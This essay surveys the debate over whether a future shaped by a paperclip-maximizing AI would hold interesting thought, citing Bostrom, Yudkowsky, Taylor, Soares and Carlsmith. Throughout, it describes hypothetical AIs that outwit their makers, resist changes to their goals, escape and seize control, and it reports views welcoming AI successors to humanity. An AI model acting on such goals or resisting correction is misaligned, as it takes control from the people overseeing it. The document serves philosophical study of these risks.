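# Whether a future shaped by a narrow misaligned optimizer would be rich in intelligence

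## The paperclip thought experiment and what "rich in intelligence" can mean

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Since the early 2000s, people who study the long-term risks of AI have used it as their standard example of a very capable machine with a pointless goal. In the usual story, the machine outwits its makers, takes control of the Earth and spreads through space, turning whatever it reaches into paperclips or equipment for making them.

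Most discussion of the story is about how to prevent it, but there is a smaller dispute about what the universe would be like afterwards. An agent that spreads across galaxies has to solve hard problems in physics, engineering and strategy, so perhaps it would fill space with thought, some of it interesting to humans. Or perhaps it would think only in order to make paperclips, and stop once they were made. How bad it would be to lose control to such a machine depends partly on which is right, at least for anyone who cares about more than human survival. The answer depends a good deal on what "rich in intelligence" means.

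### Where the paperclips came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) published the paperclip example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to argue that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. He saw nothing to rule out a superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal was as arbitrary as making paperclips, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he described how a well-meaning team could make a big mistake in designing the goal system, so that the machine starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

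Who first came up with the thought experiment is less certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said "As far as I know, it's me" in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast transcript, but added that it could still be Bostrom. Editors at LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate, have also changed their attribution. An older text of LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* credited Bostrom's 2003 paper, and a revision credited conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around that year. The later version, LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, credits Yudkowsky's messages to the Extropians, an email list for futurists.

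By Yudkowsky's account, the paperclip thought experiment began as a reply to someone who asked what right humans have to constrain the path of things smarter than themselves, since such things would surely create something worthwhile. Yudkowsky sympathized with the sentiment but thought it was factually wrong. He expected a random AI, made much bigger, to have a "randomly rolled utility function" (a utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them) whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip. The dispute over whether such a future would be rich therefore reopens the original argument.

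Yudkowsky has complained that retelling distorted the example into a story in which the AI that runs a paperclip factory takes over the world. He told Harris that nobody at a serious laboratory would be foolish enough to order a powerful AI to make paperclips. His worry was that engineers do not know how to put any chosen goal into a machine and keep it there, so the machine ends up with a random one instead. This is why LessWrong's editors renamed their entry after "squiggles".

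In the same interview he defined "paperclips" as a stand-in for "something that is worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective". The paperclips are therefore worthless by definition, but the value of everything the agent does on the way to making them remains open. So does the question of how many real AIs the label would fit. A note on *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, extends the term to any AI whose goal is some distance from human preferences, on the ground that the resulting world would be just as worthless. That claim doesn't follow from the definition and needs an argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes in *Being nicer than Clippy* that the worry about misaligned AI in principle covers goals that don't involve tiling the universe with one pattern, such as curing cancer, or a messy bundle of proxies left behind by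 training.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and why a paperclip maximizer needs physics

Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives an exact definition. The agent always picks the action that it believes will lead to the most paperclips, and its utility is linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If paperclip *i* lasts for *tᵢ* seconds, then

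U = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …

Under this formula, the agent never has enough paperclips, because the trillionth adds as much value as the first. It has reason to make paperclips early and to guard them, because each one adds value for every second it exists. Nothing else has any weight in the sum, including knowledge, thought and the agent's own survival.

Paperclips are this agent's *final goal*, meaning it pursues them for their own sake. Anything it pursues only because it leads to paperclips is an *instrumental goal*. People have both kinds. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives the example of filing a tax return, which many people set out to do though nobody has a drive to do it.

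Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, even one as silly as making paperclips. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and this skill can serve any end. He admits some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He also considers the objection that a truly rational agent would see moral facts and feel moved by them. He replies that even if such facts exist, a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. Yudkowsky makes the same point to Harris by describing a paperclip maximizer that needs no opinion about what is good. It works out how many paperclips would result from a given policy,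 finds a policy that would lead to a very large number of them, and acts on the answer.

The orthogonality thesis is about what could exist, not what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for moving from this claim of possibility to the much stronger claim that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues against the stronger claim on the grounds that, among agents that have to arise, persist and compete, goals that involve intelligence and knowledge should have a Darwinian advantage over making paperclips. If that is right, paperclip maximizers may be possible but rare.

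The other half of the theory is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. In two 2008 papers that Bostrom calls pioneering, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would show certain "basic drives" unless people explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Keeping one's goals unchanged bears most on the hope that a paperclip maximizer might come to value something else. If it foresees that it would make fewer paperclips once it loved music instead, it has a reason to prevent the change.

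An agent whose goal is to make paperclips would have reason to do science. It needs metal, and nearly all the metal in the universe is beyond Earth. To fetch it, the agent needs spacecraft that can repair and copy themselves. Building them takes a great deal of engineering, and designing their engines takes physics. Aliens might want the same metal, so the agent also needs defences and some understanding of how aliens would fight. Yudkowsky makes the point by imagining a visitor from another dimension who offers a civilization a million dollars' worth of resources per paperclip. Its people would still grow food, do research and fend off invaders, because all of these help to make paperclips. He claims that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be just as effective as that civilization.

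The civilization would use the resources it gains from the work for whatever it cares about, while the maximizer would use them only to make more paperclips. All the maximizer's thinking is *instrumental cognition*, which an agent does only to serve a final goal that does not itself include thinking. Bostrom points out a limit on how much of this thinking there would be. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is the expected result of deciding optimally with it, minus the expected result of deciding optimally without it. A fact that will never change any decision therefore has no value to such an agent, however beautiful it is, and if intelligence uses more resources than it brings in, the agent will prefer to have less of it.

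### Four things that "rich in intelligence" can mean

People who say that a maximizer's universe would or would not be rich in intelligence can have quite different things in mind:

- the amount of computation, or how much information processing goes on in total;
- the level of ability, or how hard a problem the most capable system around could solve;
- the variety of thought, or how many different problems, ideas and ways of thinking there are;
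- the presence of experience, or whether there is anyone for whom any of it feels like something.

A future can have one of these without the others. LessWrong's entry mentions an AI with the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, which might convert all the mass it could reach into computer processors. Bostrom describes an agent that calculates the decimals of pi forever. It could use more computation than every brain in history without producing a new kind of thought. He also describes an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep gathering resources to recount them, because each check very slightly raises the probability that there are 32. A maximizer that had finished its work could also retain great ability in a single planner that it rarely switched on.

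Variety and experience are also separable. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes one mind that replays a single perfect experience until the end of time, and another that makes genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not quite know whether the second is possible. Bostrom also left open whether an artificial intellect would have experiences when he wrote in 2003 of its inner life, "if it has one".

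Of these four kinds of richness, instrumental convergence gives a fairly direct reason to expect high ability, and a lot of computation while there are still problems to solve. It gives a reason to expect variety only as long as the problems stay varied, and no reason to expect experience unless one adds a theory of consciousness on which planning and learning at that level come with experience.

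### The expansion and what comes after it

The maximizer's expansion and its end state need separate treatment. During the expansion, it is still seizing matter. Bostrom pictures a sphere of infrastructure that grows at some fraction of the speed of light until the accelerating expansion of the universe carries the remaining galaxies out of reach. The end state is whatever the agent settles into once there is nothing left to take. Bostrom's "manufacturing facilities" sound like the expansion, while Yudkowsky's phrase, a universe "tiled with paperclips", describes the end state. Factories need control systems and occasional new ideas, but a heap of paperclips needs neither, so two people picturing different periods can disagree about richness without disagreeing about any fact.

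The formula for the maximizer's utility suggests that the end state would contain little thought. Matter used in a computer can't be used in a paperclip, so the agent should dismantle every computer that doesn't make or protect more paperclips than its matter could become. Bostrom offers the sea squirt as a precedent. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Even the expansion may require less thought than its scale suggests, since on Bostrom's account the agent needs to design a successful self-copying probe only once, and the copies carry out the rest of the expansion.

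Some other narrow goals would lead to a future with plenty of computation, though it is unclear how much of it would be interesting. Bostrom, for example, considers an agent that cares only about what happens in a small region around its home planet. It would still harvest the rest of the cosmos to build computers that work out ever better uses of the region and ever stronger defences around it, and this might go on indefinitely.

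### Better than what?

Disputants also mix up three comparisons, and the mixing does more damage than any vagueness about intelligence.

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, thinks it somewhat likely that a paperclip maximizer would produce more of what humans value than humans have produced so far. This is a low bar, because human history has taken place on one planet and the maximizer would have galaxies. She does not think the maximizer would produce almost as much of it as an aligned AI would.

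When Yudkowsky calls the future "lost", he is comparing it with the future an aligned AI would produce. A maximizer's future could be lost in this sense and still be worth more than all of history so far. Suppose, for illustration, that history so far is worth 1, the maximizer's future 1,000 and the aligned future a trillion. The maximizer's future would then be worth a thousand times as much as history so far, but only a billionth as much as the aligned future.

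The remaining comparison is between a paperclip maximizer's future and an empty universe, and it depends only on whether that future's value is positive or negative. LessWrong users debated this in 2013 under the title "Is a paperclipper better than nothing?" The maximizer's future could be worse than nothing if the minds that do its work can suffer.

The right comparison for a future shaped by a misaligned optimizer depends on the decision being made. Someone deciding how much effort to put into alignment needs to compare it with an aligned future, while someone weighing an AI takeover against an asteroid that would leave no successors needs to compare it with an empty one. Comparing it with history makes little difference to practical decisions, but it helps show whether the popular picture of a dead universe is accurate.

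### Four positions

Taylor holds that convergent goals would give a maximizer many interesting things to think about. Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, similarly suggests in *Let's make paperclips!* that a world devoted to paperclips would be rich in science and engineering, and perhaps in culture. Yudkowsky holds that a future without detailed inheritance from human values would contain almost nothing of worth. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on the future of AI, argues that misaligned AIs might be worth about as much as humanity's own descendants. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks that some unaligned AIs would be *good successors*, meaning that one would rather hand them control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. He argues from reciprocity, since such an AI might have done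 the same for us. Taylor and Yudkowsky are arguing about the narrow optimizer, whereas Barnett and Christiano are mostly concerned with AIs whose goals may be much richer than paperclips.

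## The case that an expanding optimizer would fill space with interesting thought

People have made this case mostly in LessWrong comments, usually in reply to Yudkowsky, so they argued it briefly and left out steps. The main versions, from Jessica Taylor, Tim Tyler and Logan Zoellner, overlap a lot but rest on slightly different claims.

### Taylor's list

In April 2022, Taylor asked why the convergent instrumental goals of a paperclip maximizer wouldn't include things that people find interesting. It would have reason to solve mathematics problems, engineer very advanced technology, and study its own history, which includes human history. It might also play games to prepare for unfamiliar situations, such as an encounter with aliens or part of itself drifting from the goal of making paperclips. It would do all this with much more computing power than humans have and better ways of thinking.

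She predicted that the life of such a machine would supply material for "many, many very interesting books". She expected them to be far more interesting than everything people have written so far, largely because the machine would be solving harder problems.

Taylor thinks people find these activities interesting partly because they share the activities' instrumental goals. She adds that a brain might store such goals in much the same form as final ones, and compares this with AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go. A finished game is scored as a win or a loss, and AlphaGo scores an unfinished position on the same scale by estimating how likely it is to win. A position that is only a means to winning therefore gets the same kind of score as winning itself. If human brains work similarly, a mathematician's love of mathematics may have started as a score of this kind, and other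 minds could have something like it.

The comparison only partly supports her argument. AlphaGo's score for a type of position should fall once those positions stop leading to wins. A maximizer that scored mathematics the same way would stop valuing it once it stopped leading to paperclips.

Taylor was arguing against the *fragility of value*, Yudkowsky's claim that leaving out one important part of human values can make a heavily optimized future nearly worthless. Boredom is one of his main examples, because a future without it might repeat a single experience forever. Taylor replied that humans get bored for a reason, since an agent with any large goal benefits from "novel logical information", meaning conclusions it could work out from what it already knows but hasn't yet. A theorem proved today might help in an unforeseen situation, so it has value even to an agent that doesn't care about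 theorems. She makes the same argument for having thoughts that refer to a real outside world, because an accurate map of it helps with almost any goal.

Taylor's conclusion is more modest than her prediction about books might suggest. She expects the maximizer to surpass history so far, but not an aligned AI.

Some numbers from *Varieties of Doom*, a long essay from about 2025 on the ways AI could go badly, show how low this bar is. The essay cites Bostrom's lower bound of 10³⁴ years of biological human life that the reachable universe could support. For comparison, a population of 580 million living on Earth for a million years comes to 5.8 × 10¹⁴ years of life. On these figures, a maximizer would match that million years if it put one part in 17 billion billion of its resources into thinking worth as much as human life. The fraction is this small mainly because the reachable universe is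 so large, but that size doesn't help if the thinking is worth nothing.

### Whose thinking counts

Yudkowsky replied to Taylor that there might be nobody there to see any of it, and definitely nobody to be happy about it. Taylor thought that a maximizer might have something like happiness. She also described a scale of attitudes to unfamiliar minds, which runs from valuing only one's own mind as it is at this moment to "whatever works", her term for valuing any kind of mind that pursues convergent goals effectively.

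Between the ends she names five stopping points, which are individualist egoism, cultural parochialism, humanism, terrestrialism and evolutionism. She doesn't define them, but the circle seems to widen from oneself to one's culture, then to humanity, to life from Earth, and to minds that evolved anywhere. Only the wide end clearly includes a paperclip maximizer. It is debatable whether terrestrialism does, since the maximizer would come from Earth but wouldn't be alive in the usual sense.

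Taylor doesn't argue that people should move to the wide end. She says she isn't sure how philosophy could settle such disagreements, and suggests looking for trades between agents who value different minds. Yudkowsky ruled out such trades because humans couldn't understand the other minds well enough to see a betrayal coming. He also doubted that the disagreement was about values, and attributed it to mistakes about how minds work.

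The scale fits awkwardly with the rest of her argument because it ranks minds, while her list is about activities. Someone with humanist views about minds could still value a beautiful proof wherever it turns up. Someone at the wide end, with the "whatever works" attitude, judges only by effectiveness, and so has to value an effective maximizer's future even if the maximizer uses one dull plan forever and nobody could write an interesting book about it.

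### Boredom as a tool

By 2011, Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of Yudkowsky in LessWrong's comments, had argued that boredom is a universal instrumental value and belongs among Omohundro's basic AI drives. He reasoned that getting stuck doing the same thing is a common bug that keeps agents from reaching their goals, and that an agent that has to do science and build spaceships needs to try different things. Programmers therefore wouldn't have to work out how human boredom functions and build it in, because a wide class of agents would acquire it by pursuing their goals well.

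His example was a gold-mining agent that wouldn't get bored of digging holes but would get bored of scientific research that didn't lead to more gold. In Tyler's view, boredom is an evolved signal that an agent has exhausted the local opportunities and should go elsewhere. On this view, people rarely tire of food or sex because both are too important to survival and reproduction. He saw human boredom as a rough approximation of what a perfectly efficient searcher would do.

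Another commenter objected that curiosity and a desire to do what works would be better motives than an aversion to repetition. A professional poker player may have to keep playing the best known strategy through a year-long losing streak, and boredom would only get in the way. Tyler asked why humans had apparently evolved boredom anyway. He guessed that the motive has to be an unpleasant feeling rather than a pleasant one, because it has to work on people who feel neither good nor bad. That may be true of humans, but it gives no reason to expect the same unpleasant feeling in an AI. His argument seems to establish that a capable agent needs some way to move on from a search that has stopped producing results, which need not involve boredom or any other feeling.

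Yudkowsky replied that the mathematics of exploration (trying options to learn about them) and exploitation (using the best option found so far) does not produce anything like human boredom. Tyler answered that the optimizer in Yudkowsky's example stops exploring only because it has nothing left to explore, and that this is a feature of the example, not of efficient optimizers in general.

This is a fair answer, but it makes the boredom depend on how much unexplored territory remains. The boredom might also apply to little of what an optimizer does. If the gold miner never tires of digging, a paperclip maximizer should never tire of making paperclips. Tyler's theory predicts varied research alongside a factory that does the same thing for billions of years.

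Taylor later took a similar view of boredom in *A case for AI alignment being difficult*. She called it a poor example of a basic human value because it is instrumental to other values, and suggested the avoidance of pain as a better example. She also argued that human values probably overlap, so losing one might do less damage than Yudkowsky claims, much as a trained neural network can keep working after losing some of its neurons. This is a reasonable point about an AI that is nearly human, but it doesn't apply to the paperclip maximizer, which lacks all of these values.

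In the discussion below the post, Taylor said she didn't worry that a humanlike AI without boredom would take over, because it would be bad at open-ended tasks. A commenter disagreed, saying that to make a humanlike AI as capable as possible, he would give it boredom in its "childhood" and then let the drive fade to zero, since the AI would learn more flexible strategies that do the same job better. Taylor agreed that instincts such as curiosity matter most early in life. She thought replacing them with learned strategies was "not obviously a big problem" for human values, but said this was unclear.

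### Zoellner's endless problems

In 2022, Logan Zoellner, who has a background in mathematics and cryptography and has worked in machine learning for over a decade, listed possible ways to solve the alignment problem. One was that AI might be "aligned by definition". He argued that if all a person wants is for the future to contain interesting stuff, nearly any AI that can colonize the universe will provide it. That person would probably be dead, but the result is almost guaranteed to be one they would have been happy with.

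Going beyond Taylor's list, Zoellner claimed that humans make poetry, music and art partly because expressing their creativity helps them think better. If that holds for minds in general, even a maximizer would have a use for something like art. Zoellner offers no evidence that it does, and art could easily help humans think for reasons specific to human brains.

Like Tyler, he thinks boredom approximates the best way to explore. He points to search patterns that fruit flies and coast guards share, and infers that a superintelligence would approximate the best way more closely and so have "better boredom".

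Zoellner's more distinctive claim is that the hard problems would never run out. Players of online games talk about the "meta", the dominant strategy that everyone eventually settles on. He doubts that the universe has one, even for an agent that only wants paperclips. Mathematicians have proved that some classes of problem are undecidable, meaning no single procedure can solve every case. If any of these affect how to fill the universe with paperclips, the maximizer will always have interesting mathematics left to do. He also made the case in a short story, *The Last Paperclip*, with a note that he doesn't want anyone to build such a machine.

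Zoellner conceded that the maximizer would be much less interesting if some trick of physics let it turn space directly into densely packed paperclips at the speed of light. Without such a trick, he thinks it would have to remain intelligent if other intelligent beings occupied most of the space it could reach. The undecidable problems are the only reason he gave for it to remain intelligent in an empty universe.

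### The argument in steps

None of the three set the argument out as a series of premises. A reconstruction that covers all of them would look something like this:

1. **Expansion through space presents hard problems that keep changing.** Whether this is true depends on how common rivals are, and on whether competition keeps producing new strategies or ends in a few perfect ones.
2. **A maximizer would explore these problems instead of repeating the first thing that works.** This is partly a mathematical question about how long an ideal agent goes on exploring.
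3. **The problems would go on repaying the cost of thinking about them for much of the maximizer's existence.** To check this, one needs an estimate of how much thought the expansion takes and how much use remains for it afterwards.
4. **The thinking would resemble what humans find interesting, because humans are interested in such things largely for their usefulness.** The relevant evidence is about where human curiosity comes from, and whether an efficient agent would have anything like it.
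5. **Interesting thought is valuable even when an agent does it only as a means, or else it brings valuable experience with it.** This needs an argument in ethics or a theory of consciousness.
6. **Suffering among the minds that do the work would not outweigh that value.** This depends on whether such minds can suffer, and on whether the maximizer would have any use for suffering.

The first, second and fourth premises are enough to show that a maximizer would do some interesting thinking, but the thinking would fill space only if the third also holds. Taylor's comparison with history barely depends on the third, since a tiny fraction of the universe would be enough, but it does depend on the fifth and sixth. Showing that the maximizer would soon stop thinking would therefore weaken Zoellner's version much more than Taylor's.

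The fourth premise has had the least defence relative to how much the argument depends on it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats three things as separate features of the human brain: the impulse to investigate, the enjoyment of investigating, and the belief that knowledge is worth having for its own sake. If they are separate, an agent could have the impulse, or some substitute for it, without the other two.

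A commenter on *Why No *Interesting* Unaligned Singularity?* suggested that human values may be more generic than they look, because much of their apparent complexity comes from a few drives, such as curiosity and the pursuit of power, that other minds would share. The post's author agreed with another commenter that a universe of AI empires expanding at close to the speed of light sounds at least slightly cool. But he said that the idea of a space empire already reflects a lot of what humans care about, and that efficient behaviour on such a scale might be really boring. A similar worry applies to the books Taylor imagines, since a human author would choose which parts of the maximizer's life to include.

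### People who welcome AI successors

Several people who think it would be fine, or even good, for AI to replace humanity rely on arguments that are easy to confuse with Taylor's. Beff Jezos, the online persona behind effective accelerationism (a movement that wants faster AI progress), wrote in 2022 that an advanced AI couldn't spread through the galaxy while devoting most of its resources to "low utility inanimate objects". In his view, anyone who thinks otherwise doesn't understand intelligence. Jezos is claiming that a paperclip maximizer would fail, whereas Taylor assumes that one succeeds and asks what the result would look like.

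The philosopher Nick Land also disputes the starting point. As *Varieties of Doom* summarizes his view, intelligence by its nature makes itself more sophisticated, and a self-improving AI would probably do well to value intelligence as a final goal. Such an AI would no longer be a narrow optimizer. The 2026 paper *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* gives a Darwinian version of the idea. If these arguments are right, the paperclip future is unlikely and Taylor's argument has little to apply to. But they give no reason to expect anything interesting from a maximizer that did win.

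The roboticist Hans Moravec argues in *Mind Children* that Darwinian pressure will push human and machine minds towards the same optimal form. He thinks people should be indifferent about being replaced, because the human form will not last long either way. His argument does not depend on how interesting the resulting minds would be.

*Varieties of Doom* comes closest to Tyler, and gives a 90% chance that AI successors would get bored. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so once it has repeated a word it becomes more likely to repeat it again, and it can get stuck in a loop. The essay argues that working agents built on such models will almost certainly need a way to break these loops. Boredom might be the same mechanism over longer periods, or a drive to explore more when learning slows down. The essay allows that some versions of boredom would have no value to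 humans. A loop-breaker would also not prevent planned repetition, such as running a paperclip factory.

Even so, the essay treats a paperclip maximizer as worthless. It describes a choice between two buttons. One carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe that kills about 95% of people and permanently ends industrial civilization. The other carries a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and then colonizes the universe. The author would press the second button if the AI were a recognizable successor species, trained on human culture and with humanlike rewards, but would press the first if it were a paperclip maximizer.

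## The case that the future would be monotonous and worthless

Taylor and Tyler were both arguing against *Value is Fragile*, a short essay Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 for the blog Overcoming Bias. He claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless whatever steers it has goals that reliably inherit human morals and metamorals in detail. Metamorals are roughly the standards people use to criticize and revise their morals. He did not defend the claim in full because he thought that would mean going back through three-quarters of his posts on the blog. The essay is mostly examples and conclusions, so some steps in the argument have to come from later writing.

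### Minds that lack a single value

Yudkowsky imagines a mind that shares almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays one experience forever. He thinks its future would be worthless.

Another mind wants the feelings that humans most enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels as though it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without doing any of these things. Philosophers call a device that supplies such feelings an experience machine. Yudkowsky considers this future repetitive too, even though the mind constantly feels that it is meeting something new.

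The optimizer whose real discoveries nobody enjoys is the reverse case. A universe without witnesses, Yudkowsky thinks, might as well not exist.

Yudkowsky's examples suggest that the value of a future is more like a product than a sum, so a single zero can make the total zero. In a sum of ten equal parts, losing one would still leave nine-tenths of the total. He thinks the loss of any one of several values would make the future worthless, but that this isn't true of every value.

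Yudkowsky's examples persuade only readers who share his judgement of them. Joe Carlsmith mentions in *An even deeper atheism* that some of his friends endorse repeating the best experience forever, or spending eternity in experience machines. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that these are rather specific ways for values to be "slightly different". Carlsmith also quotes Yudkowsky's broader claim that if one starts with an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and begins to mutate it, the value of what an AI makes from it falls off rapidly. Three hand-picked examples are weak evidence for that, since someone else could pick three changes that barely matter.

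In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of an AI that lacks only a preference for novelty to illustrate how human values fit together. They don't expect anyone to build such an AI, because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could almost surely stop it from acting before they had finished.

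Yudkowsky foresaw Tyler's objection that boredom must be universal because it evolved for a reason. He answers that evolution turned a means into an end. Seeking novelty helped human ancestors reproduce, but evolution gave them a feeling that they act on whether or not it leads to children. Taylor says something similar about how human brains store instrumental goals, but the two disagree about whether other minds would do the same. Yudkowsky expects most maximizers to explore only as much as is efficient and then repeat the best thing they have found, which is partly a mathematical claim. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, another page of the supplement, argues that such an AI wouldn't be making a mistake, because its actions aren't answers to the question of how to have fun.

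### "No free lunch"

Yudkowsky extends the argument from these near-human minds to the paperclip maximizer with a principle he calls "no free lunch". He argues that good things come about only when an agent that wants them works to produce them. Even a paperclip maximizer has to make its paperclips, and humans would likewise have to make a wonderful future. Human values exist physically, as patterns in human brains, and if an AI destroys those patterns, nothing is left that would want to bring them back.

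This principle is false as a general rule about the universe, since evolution valued nothing yet produced people, friendship and music. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, calling evolution's stupidity "morally miraculous". The principle is more plausible where one optimizer controls all the matter. Evolution left much matter and energy unused, whereas a maximizer has a use for every atom, which leaves little room for valuable things to arise by accident.

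By-products are harder to rule out. Taylor thinks that making paperclips would produce interesting thought as a by-product, even if nobody valued it. Yudkowsky and Soares address this more directly in *Losing the Future*, also from the supplement. They allow that the most efficient version of some very deep form of thinking might be conscious. But they doubt that an AI would need to use most of its matter and energy for such deep thinking, whether it wanted tiny titanium cubes (their replacement for paperclips) or a thousand different strange things. They argue that the main reason to expect a particular feature of minds in the distant future is that something wants it to be there.

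Yudkowsky and Soares say their best guess is that efficient thinking doesn't need consciousness. Deep Blue, the chess computer, chose its moves by estimating its chances of winning, and they see no reason why running it on pleasure and pain would have made it more efficient. They add that many AI enthusiasts in the 2000s wrongly thought the only realistic way to build AI was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron. Their mistake is decent evidence that there are many ways to think, but it doesn't show which of them come with experience.

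### The answer to cosmopolitans

Some people in AI would be content with a future that belonged to nonhuman minds. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone and humans turned out not to be the final form of intelligent life. According to the New York Times, Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for taking humanity's side in an argument about this. Yudkowsky and Soares quote both stories in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* and reply that they are cosmopolitans too.

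Yudkowsky had already taken this position in 2009. He doesn't object to a galactic civilization of beings whose pleasures he can't imagine, and he thinks a good future would look like that. But he argues that a taste for strange and varied minds is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximizer lacks. He compares moral progress to building a better mousetrap. The builder may drop an old design rule to satisfy a higher rule about what makes a good mousetrap, but a builder who drops every rule ends up with a heap of wood shavings. He thinks people can likewise improve on present human morals only by using standards they already have.

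Soares (2023), in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, distinguishes his selfish desires, such as wanting vanilla ice cream, from his inclusive ones, such as wanting alien minds to have their own alien satisfactions. The inclusive desires are still his own, and others need not return them. A person who wishes an ant queen well can't expect the same from the ant queen. Soares suspects that his critics hear him demanding an AI that likes vanilla. He hears them claiming that an AI will automatically come to share cosmopolitanism, which he considers a very specific thing to care about. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, he hopes that humanity's children will have values that would make him boggle, but fears a "valueless wasteland".

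Soares doesn't think complicated goals would prevent a worthless future. In a parable reprinted in the supplement, an AI engineer says he isn't worried because he values complexity, and the AI's goals are bound to be complex. The AI then escapes, burns every living thing for fuel, and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. The puppets resemble humans and satisfy some abstract drives left over from the AI's training. No two of their utterances are alike, but no one is there to experience them, because the AI never had feelings and has since had itself taken apart. Soares's argument doesn't require a simple goal, so he would apply it to many AIs that are nothing like a paperclip maximizer.

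Yudkowsky and Soares say cosmopolitans face a "cosmic paradox of tolerance", because anyone who wants a diverse future has to refuse control to a mind that would make everything the same. Cosmopolitans could one day accept such minds as neighbours, with suitable guardrails, but not as sole rulers.

This shows only that a cosmopolitan future needs somebody in power who wants it, not that the somebody must be human. In the comments on Soares's post, Paul Christiano said that Soares had not engaged with people like Sutton and the economist Robin Hanson. He summarized their view as being that humans and AIs will probably want different things, but that humans shouldn't make huge sacrifices, or keep AIs as slaves forever, to make sure that human values win. On this view, the paperclip example is misleading because it presupposes a sterile outcome. Another commenter accepted that cosmopolitan values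 probably don't arise by default but thought they might be easy to instil. Soares denied that he was setting up a claim about how easy it would be. That leaves open most of what matters about real AIs, since the need for these values would not be much of an obstacle if engineers could instil them easily.

### Why a small error can cost nearly everything

Carlsmith looked for a formal argument that slightly wrong values lead to worthless futures. The closest he found is *extremal Goodhart*, a variant of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. Suppose that the right values and some slightly wrong ones give similar scores to all familiar options. A powerful optimizer searches a far larger set of options, where the two scores may diverge. If they are completely unrelated there, we should expect the option with the highest wrong score to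 be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, and therefore worthless.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. A society values the number of *different* good experiences that people have, but builds a machine to maximize the number of good experiences. Each new experience takes 1,000 units of resources to create. As long as nobody can copy an experience exactly, every good experience is different, so the two counts are equal for every option. Then someone invents a way to make exact copies using 1 unit each, and the machine has a million units to use.

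| What the machine could do | Different good experiences | All good experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Create 100 new experiences | 100 | 100 |
| Create 1,000 new experiences | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Create 1 and spend the rest on copies of it | 1 | 999,001 |

The machine chooses the last row, which the society likes least. It produces only one distinct experience where 1,000 were possible. With a billion units, it would still produce only one where a million were possible, so the same mistake in its values would do a thousand times as much harm.

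A small mistake in values can ruin everything, but a slightly smaller one may do no harm. Suppose the machine values a copy at only a small fraction of a new experience. If that fraction is below a thousandth, copying produces less value than creating new experiences with the same resources, so the machine creates 1,000 new experiences, just as the society wanted. If the fraction is two-thousandths, it creates one experience and copies it 999,000 times. Carlsmith argues more generally that extremal Goodhart is not an airtight argument, and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the right and wrong scores diverge.

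The example also illustrates a point that Yudkowsky and Soares make in the supplement, that an AI with partly human values would not necessarily give humans part of what they want, though people often assume it would. An AI that held all the right values but gave them little weight would do so. A machine that spent 1% of its budget as the society wished would produce 10 different experiences, or 1% of the best possible result. The machine in the table fully shares the society's love of good experiences and misses only one detail, yet it produces a tenth as much. Sharing most of someone's values can therefore be worth less to them than giving all of their values a small share of the resources.

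### The same argument applied to humans

Carlsmith also formulates the fragility claim in terms of agents in general. Suppose two agents, A and B, have values that still differ slightly after each has reflected on them. If someone optimizes the future very intensely for A's values, one should expect by default that it will have little value by B's.

If humans would find an AI's ideal future worthless, the AI may think the same of theirs, which would give it more reason to gamble on taking control. Carlsmith thinks that where takeover is easy, we can expect it even if value isn't fragile, because an AI might get 99% of what it wants in a world that humans run and still seize power for the last 1%. He thinks the fragility of value matters most directly in explaining why people might dislike what the AI did after taking over.

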